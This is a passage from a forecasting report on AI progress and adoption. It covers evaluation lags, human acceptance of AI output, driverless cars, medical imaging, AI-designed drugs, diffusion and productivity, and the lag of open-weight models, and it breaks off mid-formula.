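These results could mislead a forecaster into expecting too much from AI scores, but academic studies often lead to the opposite error. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used an AI model to screen more than 112,000 papers and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. On Epoch AI's capability index, the median gap between the best model a paper tested and the best one available at the time of the test was 10.45 points.

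For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. A gap of 10.45 points is therefore roughly a year of progress, and Gringras and Salahshoor found that it was growing by about 4 points a year. Of the abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A reader could easily take "AI fails at diagnosis" to describe today's best systems when the researchers had tested a cheap model from two years earlier.

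The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when their tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months of progress. Those papers may be more careful than average in other ways. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat the tests, so they can't say how often a better model would have changed the conclusion.

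A negative result from an old or restricted model is weak evidence about what the best model can do. A forecaster should therefore check the model's name and release date, whether it could use tools, and whether its extended reasoning was switched on. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether extended reasoning was on.

### Estimating an accepted share

The table compares automatic scores with human acceptance rates in the two studies that measured both. If everything that people accepted had also passed the automatic check, dividing the acceptance rate by the automatic score gives the share of passing work that people accepted.

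| Test | Passed automatic check | People accepted | Accepted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, five models, adjusted | 56% | 32% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified, five models, unadjusted | 56% | 21% | 38% |
| Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 35% |

With nothing better to go on, a forecaster could start from an accepted share of about 45%, with a range from 35% to 57%. The share of attempts that people would accept is then

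accepted = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*,

where *s* is the automatic score, *a* is the accepted share, and *b* is the share of failed outputs that people would accept anyway. METR's check of failed changes puts *b* at about 4%. If a new model scores 80% on a coding benchmark, the estimate is 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.04, or about 37%, with a range from 29% to 46%. This covers first attempts without feedback. The formula doesn't apply to the Remote Labor Index's 15.8%, which already measures human acceptance, or to Epoch's 65%, which measures requirements met within each task.

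A company can get a better estimate from its own work. It should take a random sample of AI outputs that passed its automatic checks, mix in some human work, and ask the people who would be responsible for the results to judge them without knowing who produced what. Suppose they accept 30 of 60 AI outputs and 32 of 40 human ones. The AI acceptance rate is 50%, with an interval of about 38% to 62%. Dividing it by the human rate of 80% gives an adjusted rate of 63%. The reviewers should also record how long each rejected output would take to repair, since a draft that needs ten minutes of work may still save an afternoon.

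An acceptance rate can go out of date within months. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index matched the human acceptance rate on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but accepted two to three times too many projects from the next models it judged. Newer models had become better at producing work that looked finished, so the acceptance rate fell even though the work improved. The rate rose on Epoch's chart-making task, where the output went from needing human revision to being acceptable most of the time.

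Progress across many tasks may be steadier than this. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on over 6,000 text tasks. It found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks and concluded that AI mostly improves gradually and broadly. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the acceptance trend for a whole occupation more confidently than the trend for one task.

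A sensible rule is to measure the accepted share again after each major model release, and to widen the range considerably once the figure is more than about six months old. METR's share describes models from 2024 and 2025, so its range already needs widening. Direct acceptance rates on a fixed set of tasks change more predictably. The Remote Labor Index's best rate rose about sixfold in less than a year, so 15.8% is a reasonable minimum for the best models of late 2026. An old accepted share is not a minimum, because a new model can pass many more automatic checks without satisfying people at the same rate.

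## AI in cars, clinics and drug development

A client can reject a bad floor plan and lose little, but a driverless car's mistake could kill a passenger and a missed tumour could kill a patient. Companies therefore need much stronger evidence before selling AI for such uses, and often a regulator's permission as well. Work on AI for driving, medical imaging and drug design has gone on long enough to show how many years this takes and how much of the delay comes from the AI.

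### Driverless cars from 2004 to 2026

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course of about 150 miles. No vehicle finished, and the best covered 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. DARPA held a third contest in November 2007 on the streets of a closed air force base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors won.

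Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in one of its cars through Austin, Texas. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016, and in October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

Waymo's service was small for years. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver only in February 2023. Weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that at this rate weekly rides could reach a million by early 2026. In June 2026 Waymo was giving about 500,000 rides a week, so growth had slowed sharply.

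### What companies had promised

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo's public service opened three years after that deadline. General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in 2019, and its subsidiary Cruise first carried members of the public in 2022. Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the technology.

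Forecasts of scale missed by much more. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In June 2026 Waymo had 3,871. Waymo was also too optimistic. In 2018 it announced a plan to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars within about two years of the start of production, and said the cars could provide a million trips a day. Its half a million trips a week come to about 71,000 a day.

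These well-known misses can't show how late a typical forecast was. The companies that opened a service did so about three years late. Where forecasts were about scale, the scale reached was still a tenth or less of the forecast several years after the deadline.

### The crash record

Waymo has published a comparison of its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company estimates that people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,024 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, or 95% fewer.

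The size of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes depends on the human benchmark. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. This is reasonable because Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but without the adjustment the reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also explains most of the variation between cities. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, largely because human drivers have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

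The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles and judged only 22% serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that serious in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million.

Evidence of this kind takes a long time to collect because serious crashes are rare. If a fleet drives some number of miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be up to about 3 divided by that number. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was safer. Crashes on American roads kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so showing the same for deaths would take about 250 million miles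 without one. Waymo passed that distance only in 2026.

### Why California closed the freeways to Waymo

The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides only in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and it decided that Waymo's fixes had not worked. The new order lasts until Waymo shows that its fixes work.

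The order covers only California, but Waymo chose to extend the freeway pause to its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway rides had been available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Waymo's taxis still run on city streets.

Here the regulator stopped the service, but the cause was a weakness in the AI. Construction zones are temporary and varied, so a car can drive millions of miles safely and still handle them badly. According to the Potter account, one Waymo also tried to get past a police traffic break, another situation where normal traffic rules don't apply.

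Comparing Arizona with California also suggests that the technology caused most of the earlier delay. Arizona's governor invited driverless tests in 2015, and the state asked companies for little more than written assurances, but Waymo did not open to the public there until 2020. California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, almost three years after the Arizona opening. Law can account for at most those three years, and probably less, because San Francisco is harder to drive in. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile there as in Phoenix.

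Regulators do make failures more damaging for companies. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review backed by some 30 countries, cites a forecast in which surveyed experts expect driverless cars to still be uncommon in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulators. Judging by the record so far, unusual situations on the road have been a bigger obstacle.

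### Medical imaging and the radiologists who stayed

Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but also said "It might be ten years", according to Inside Story. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed, and distinguishes the prediction about AI from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their model CheXNet had beaten the average performance of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in a test on 420 chest X-rays.

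The advice was wrong. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites the official projection of 5% growth for radiology from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

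A shortage of approved products can't explain this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 531 AI radiology devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,059 by December 5, 2025. Many of these products don't read scans. Of the 350 devices that *AI in imaging* examined, 124 were hardware, a category that includes scanners with AI built in.

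Clearance is fairly easy to get. About 97% of the devices cleared by 2023 went through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that its drug works in patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices across all fields of medicine to a registered trial, and only three of those trials measured how patients fared. They found trials mainly through links in FDA documents, so they probably missed some. Even so, clearance of an imaging tool is weaker evidence of benefit than approval of a drug.

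It is also weak evidence of use. American doctors bill insurers with standard codes, and *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* reports that only 16 codes existed for AI procedures and calls payment "the gatekeeper" to clinical adoption. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* describes a study by Wu, which found that only two of those procedures had more than 10,000 insurance claims by mid-2023, one for assessing heart disease and one for detecting diabetic eye disease. Claims understate use, because a hospital can also pay for AI software by subscription or receive it with a scanner.

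Imaging AI is delayed partly by its own performance. Most of the registered trials excluded groups of patients whom hospitals have to treat, and Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a finding that 6% of 950 cleared devices had recalls, nearly half within a year of clearance. But even a perfect image reader would not replace radiologists in the United States under current rules. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and it remains unsettled who is liable when software misses a diagnosis. *Meeting the Moment*, published by the National Academy of Medicine, links the software's limitations to the liability problem, since doctors are wary of taking responsibility for software whose reasoning they can't inspect.

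Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures, so software that saves them time on images leaves more time for this other work. Cheaper scans have also increased demand, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A forecast that AI will read a given type of scan as well as a radiologist could be correct for decades without hospitals employing fewer radiologists.

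### Where "three to five years" comes from

Bengio and colleagues write that health-care AI with human-level accuracy in research settings "often" needs three to five more years before widespread deployment. They attribute the delay to regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. This seems to be the kind of estimate a forecaster needs, so its basis matters.

The source they cite is *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution essay by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis. The essay is mainly about obstacles, and its main evidence is job advertisements, which show how few hospitals were looking for people with AI skills. These data measure how common AI was at the time, not how long a set of products took to get from an accuracy result to widespread use. The essay's date also casts doubt on the estimate, because three to five years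 after the demonstrations of 2016 and 2017 is 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 Goldfarb and Teodoridis were still asking why adoption lagged.

*How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* gives the main alternative figure, an average of 17 years for health care innovations to reach deployment. This figure is no better, and Morris and colleagues considered figures of this kind to be of limited use.

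A delay of three to five years does fit one narrow use, detecting diabetic eye disease. In December 2016 researchers at Google reported software that matched eye specialists at spotting the disease in photographs of the retina. In April 2018 the FDA authorised another company's product, IDx-DR, to detect it without a specialist reading the images. Doctors have had a billing code for this kind of test since 2021, one of the codes tracked in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*. Authorisation came a little over a year after the Google report, and routine payment after about four years.

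A forecaster could use three to five years as an estimate for the first paid use of a narrow diagnostic tool, but not for its widespread use. The estimate is based only on tools that reached paid use, so it assumes that the new tool will too.

### Drugs designed with AI

Drug companies use AI to choose a *target*, usually a protein that a drug will act on, or to design a molecule that acts on it. As of October 2026 the FDA had approved no drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

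Early results from human trials were encouraging. A 2024 analysis led by Boston Consulting Group found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had passed Phase I and 4 of 10 had passed Phase II. The samples are so small that the 95% Wilson intervals run from 69% to 96% for Phase I and from 17% to 69% for Phase II. The Phase II result is therefore compatible with AI-discovered drugs having no advantage over other drugs.

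IQVIA's 2026 comparison is more careful. It covers small drug companies, and its AI group includes only programmes confirmed to have used AI. Roland reports that 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for other programmes at similar companies. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs have completed Phase III to compare the groups.

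The difference may be real. If AI had merely helped weak drugs through Phase I, more should have failed in Phase II, and they didn't. But the group is small, and most of its programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Known targets tend to be safer, so the choice of targets may explain part of the advantage.

A higher Phase I success rate has a limited effect on the chance of approval because most drugs that pass Phase I fail later. The table starts from Chancellor's rates for all drugs and changes only the first one or two stages, so Phase III stays at 55.0% and regulatory review at 91.8%.

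| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent average for all drugs | 47.3% | 28.0% | 6.7% |
| AI programmes' Phase I rate | 75% | 28.0% | 10.6% |
| Every drug passes Phase I | 100% | 28.0% | 14.1% |
| AI programmes' Phase I rate and the early Phase II result | 75% | 40% | 15.1% |

If 75% of drugs passed Phase I, the likelihood of approval would rise by about four percentage points, to about 11%. Even if every drug passed Phase I, it would reach only 14%. More than 75% of all programmes passed Phase I in 2006–08, so a 75% pass rate would not be new.

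AI can help in Phase I by designing molecules that the body absorbs well and that don't interfere with proteins other than their target. Acting on the target may still not help patients, so an AI advantage in Phase II would be much better evidence that AI is solving the main problem in drug development.

The most closely watched test of AI in drug development is rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In an early Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a September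 2026 study reporting that the drug may also reverse ageing, as estimated from proteins. This surrogate measure adds little evidence that patients with the lung disease will live longer.

The tracker lists one AI candidate that its developer dropped in Phase I and another that failed an early Phase II trial. In 2025 Recursion, another company that relies heavily on AI, stopped developing REC-994, a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

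The first approval of an AI-discovered drug may come in early 2027, when the FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. The FDA usually approves drugs that get this far. But people disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations of molecules. A forecast that "the FDA will approve an AI-discovered drug in 2027" could be judged wrong even if the FDA approves zasocitinib, unless the forecaster says in advance who decides what counts.

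Little of the delay for these drugs comes from the AI. Insilico says it went from choosing a target to a molecule ready for safety studies in about 18 months. Drugs take about 14 years on average to go from idea to launch, including about 10 years of human trials, so faster design can save at most about four years. The law requires the trials, but they are long largely because doctors must wait to see whether patients improve or suffer harm.

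### The years from demonstration to service

The table shows the time from a convincing demonstration to the first ordinary service, meaning one that the public could use or that insurers would routinely pay for.

| Use | Convincing demonstration | First ordinary service | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi, from the contest | City-driving contest, November 2007 | Public rides in Phoenix, October 2020 | 13 years |
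| Driverless taxi, from the solo ride | Passenger alone in a car, October 2015 | Public rides in Phoenix, October 2020 | 5 years |
| AI detection of diabetic eye disease | Accuracy study, December 2016 | Billing code, 2021 | 4 years |
| AI reading of chest X-rays without a radiologist | Accuracy study, November 2017 | None yet in the United States | 9 years so far |
| AI-designed drug | Published Phase II result, June 2025 | None yet | Over a year so far |

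How long driverless taxis took to reach deployment depends heavily on which demonstration starts the count. The 2007 vehicles drove on a closed base, while Mahan's 2015 ride was on public roads with nobody to take over. The 2015 ride is the better starting point for a forecast because its conditions were closer to those of the service. Even counting from then, Waymo took more than ten years to reach half a million rides a week. For clinical AI, a trial in ordinary clinics is likewise a better starting point than an accuracy study on stored images.

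AI for chest X-rays has taken longer to reach clinics than AI for diabetic eye disease, partly because the task is broader. The eye disease software checks for one condition and refers doubtful cases to a specialist. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to notice anything that might be wrong, including things nobody asked about.

Better models should shorten these delays by different amounts. A more capable driving system could satisfy California's regulator within months, since it would remove the reason for the order. Deployment of a more accurate image reader would have to wait for Medicare to change its payment rule, which could happen in a year or never. Drugs designed by a better model would still need about ten years of trials, so a molecule that an AI model designs in December 2026 is unlikely to reach patients outside trials before the late 2030s.

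## From release to first users and to wide use

Companies can release most software as soon as it is finished, so the main delay comes afterwards, while people decide whether and how to use it. This delay can last from a few days to several decades, depending on whether a forecast is about the first users, use by half the population, or a visible change in a country's economic output.

### How long earlier technologies took to spread

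Electric power is the best-known slow case. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with dynamos, the generators in early power stations, in a 1990 article. American power stations began operating in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached half about two decades later. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large savings came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-storey buildings. Owners whose old factories still ran well had little reason to rebuild, and manufacturing productivity didn't jump until the 1920s.

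Other technologies have also taken decades to reach wide use. Atkin et al. (2014) cite Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's study of when countries adopted major inventions, and Edwin Mansfield's work on steelmakers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives adoption figures for American homes.

| Technology | Counted from | Counted to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 major technologies | Invention | Adoption in the average country | 45 years |
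| Electric motors in US factories | First power stations | Half of factory power | About 40 years |
| Electricity on US farms | Electrification of cities | Farm households | Over 30 years |
| Personal computer | First mass-market model, 1981 | Most US homes | 20 years |
| New coke ovens and annealing lines | Introduction | Half of major US iron and steel firms | Over 10 years |

Jobs related to new technologies also spread slowly from place to place. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) searched patents, job advertisements and companies' earnings calls for phrases linked to new technologies. They found that 56% of the technologies with the largest economic impact came from two American locations, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor. The working-paper version, by Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, estimated that hiring for related jobs took around 50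 years to spread to other places.

These delays are hard to apply to AI. The 45 years is an average across countries, many of them poor, and Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. Farms had to wait for somebody to build power lines, whereas most people who might use AI already own a phone or computer. The lists also have survivorship bias, because they contain only technologies that spread. The delays are most relevant to AI where a firm would have to reorganise its work, as the factory owners did.

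### How many people and firms use AI

*Generative AI*, which produces text, images or code, has reached individuals unusually fast. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet reached 20% after two years and the personal computer reached 20% after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The comparison favors AI because an early personal computer cost well over $1,000, while anyone can try a chatbot free in a few minutes.

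By May 2026 the American figure was 62%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* If the two surveys are comparable, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits them with a growth rate of about 0.5 per year, and would pass 80% in early 2028 and 90% in late 2029. But a steeper curve with a ceiling of 75% fits the same two points equally well and never reaches 80%. A forecaster therefore needs some other reason to believe that the last quarter of the population will start using AI.

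Use also varies greatly between countries. Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore and 0.2 for Nigeria, a 23-fold difference in use per working-age person. The comparison covers only one chatbot, which may be less available or less well known in some countries than its rivals.

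Estimates of how many firms use AI differ so much that the choice of survey can determine a forecast. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The US Census Bureau's survey put the share of American businesses at 18% in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in timing, wording, the mix of firms and who answers. Weighting by size also changes the estimate. In the Census survey for February 2024, 5% of American businesses used AI, but they employed 9% of workers.

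*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. In Canada, by contrast, 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI, although the share planning to use it had more than doubled since 2024, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

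*More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of British firms with fewer than ten employees have adopted AI, compared with 44% of those with 250 or more. It also finds that good management, such as skill at setting targets, is more strongly associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Well-run firms may simply try everything earlier, but the result fits David's account of electricity, in which firms could easily buy electric motors but found it harder to build new factories to suit them.

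### From having used AI to using it for hours

The 62% of individuals counted as AI users include occasional users, such as someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe last spring. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of individuals, use it every day. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which of those they used AI for. They found use in many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half of workers had adopted it, a pattern they call "widespread but shallow".

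Bick and colleagues also tested whether researchers could have predicted who would adopt AI. Several teams have published scores for how much of each occupation's work AI could affect, and these scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People who control their own work tend to use it more. So a claim that AI can do an occupation's tasks is only a rough guide to whether people in that occupation will use it.

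*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in records of chatbot conversations. Only 0.4% of occupations had at least three quarters of their tasks appear in the conversations, and AI agents could complete more kinds of work than people asked for. The conversations came from a free service that ran ChatGPT models, many of them old, so the percentage probably understates today's use.

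The hours are also very unequal. In *AI and Time at Work*, a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 American adults, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) report that 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. Another 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Spending is similarly concentrated. In the summer 2026 round of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, 78% of firms used AI, but 2% of firms accounted for more than half of all AI spending. The executives used AI for an average of 2.1 hours a week, up from 1.5 the previous winter.

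A simple formula turns hours into an expected effect on productivity:

gain in output per hour ≈ share of hours that use AI × saving within those hours.

In 2024 Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours, and that this could raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875% (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). The second range is 25% of the first, so they assumed a saving of 25%. At that saving, AI would have to assist 40% of work hours to raise productivity by 10%.

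### Why output lags behind use

The share of workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026 in the European Central Bank's monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office but is yet to transform* (2026). Users report saving a median of three hours a week, or nearly 8% of their working time. If every user saved that much and spent the time producing more, output per hour would rise by about 4% across all workers.

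Executives report much less. In the summer 2026 survey, they estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth at their firms over three years, about 0.6% in all. They expected 0.6 points a year over the next three. The previous winter, 89% had reported no effect. Both groups are partly guessing, since workers may overestimate the time they save and executives may not notice small gains. But the gap is too large for those errors alone to explain, and the saved time could go to several places.

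Checking AI output takes up some of the time it saves. According to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026), 56% of European users said they completed more work with AI. Those who did not most often cited the extra time they spent on review.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, show the same problem in software. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. Yet the firms did not complete significantly more tasks or projects, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes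 needed revision. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had grown harder, which would hide a gain.

That result covers whole firms, including developers who used the agents little, and the agents were still new to most firms in March 2026. An increase of up to 12% would still be valuable. The result is good evidence that code is a poor measure of output, but weaker evidence about what firms will achieve once they reorganise their reviews.

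Reorganising also takes time. Measured productivity dips before it rises, a pattern economists call a *J-curve*. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns four of them for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output per person falls by 4% that year, even if the new arrangement later raises it by 10%. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, said in July 2026 that some firms had become less productive while they learned, most had not used AI on any scale, and perhaps 10% had worked out how to use it and gained a great deal. The average gain across all firms is small, although it could rise quickly as more of them finish learning.

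Statisticians may also miss real gains. The research organisation RAND notes that gross domestic product (GDP) largely leaves out free services such as chatbots and captures improvements in quality poorly. People may also use the time they save for leisure. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied browsing on American home devices from 2021 to 2024. Adopting AI substantially increased leisure browsing but did not change the time households spent on productive digital tasks. If households did the same tasks better, output figures would not show the benefit.

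AI has already raised American GDP through data-centre construction and higher share prices, but these effects are weak evidence of how useful it is. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, companies' spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which does not count as American output. The construction boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, brought the total to 0.6%. Furman also sees signs that people are producing more with AI, but calls them "debatable and not large", and the 0.6% excludes any such gains.

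American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), finds that most of the acceleration came before generative AI had spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the acceleration disappears after adjusting for hours worked and for how intensively firms use their equipment. A forecaster who needs a single figure for AI's effect on productivity so far could use half a percent, with zero as a realistic possibility.

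### The fastest users

A developer's own staff can use a model before its release. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the code the company added in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Few other firms are close to this. The 45-fold increase measures the amount of code, which Chen and Stratton found to be a misleading guide to finished software.

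Scientists have also adopted AI quickly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it daily, roughly twice the proportion among American users in general. Of those surveyed, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested ideas and 25% a shrinking one, so the delay seems to have moved from having ideas to testing them.

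Effects appear among early adopters long before they show in national figures. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 to monthly payroll records. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier path than employment at firms without AI. All of the difference came from reduced hiring at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These small adopters employ too few workers to change the national total, so Danish employment figures miss the decline, and extrapolating from these firms would wrongly suggest a nationwide collapse in hiring.

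Attackers have also been early users. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold commercial ones. The centre found that the attacks were quicker, cheaper and more persistent, but it saw no new kinds of attack. It judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

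### How far open-weight models lag

Developers of closed models can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. They lose these controls when they release an *open-weight* model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it privately. For forecasting misuse, the important delay is therefore often the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed one.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of AI capability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag can therefore mean a substantial difference in ability.

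Other measures give shorter or longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts the lag at roughly two to three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or similar ones. Real tasks are new to the model, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a user could do with it.

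The lag also changes abruptly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it was nearly ten months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The gap in the benchmark comparison was smallest only weeks later, when DeepSeek released R1. Because one release can shorten the lag by months, forecasting a range is safer. For a closed model released in December 2026, a range of three to ten months would put an open equivalent between March and October 2027.

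Open-weight models are still a small part of the American market. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used an open model. This low share matters to companies that sell AI, but much less to people worried about misuse.

### First use and wide use in a forecast

A forecast of danger often turns on first use. If the question is whether anyone will use AI to shut down a hospital's computers in 2027, one capable group is enough, and it makes no difference whether most hospitals have adopted AI themselves. Suppose *N* people can run a model, and each has a probability *q* of using it for a particular kind of harm within a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

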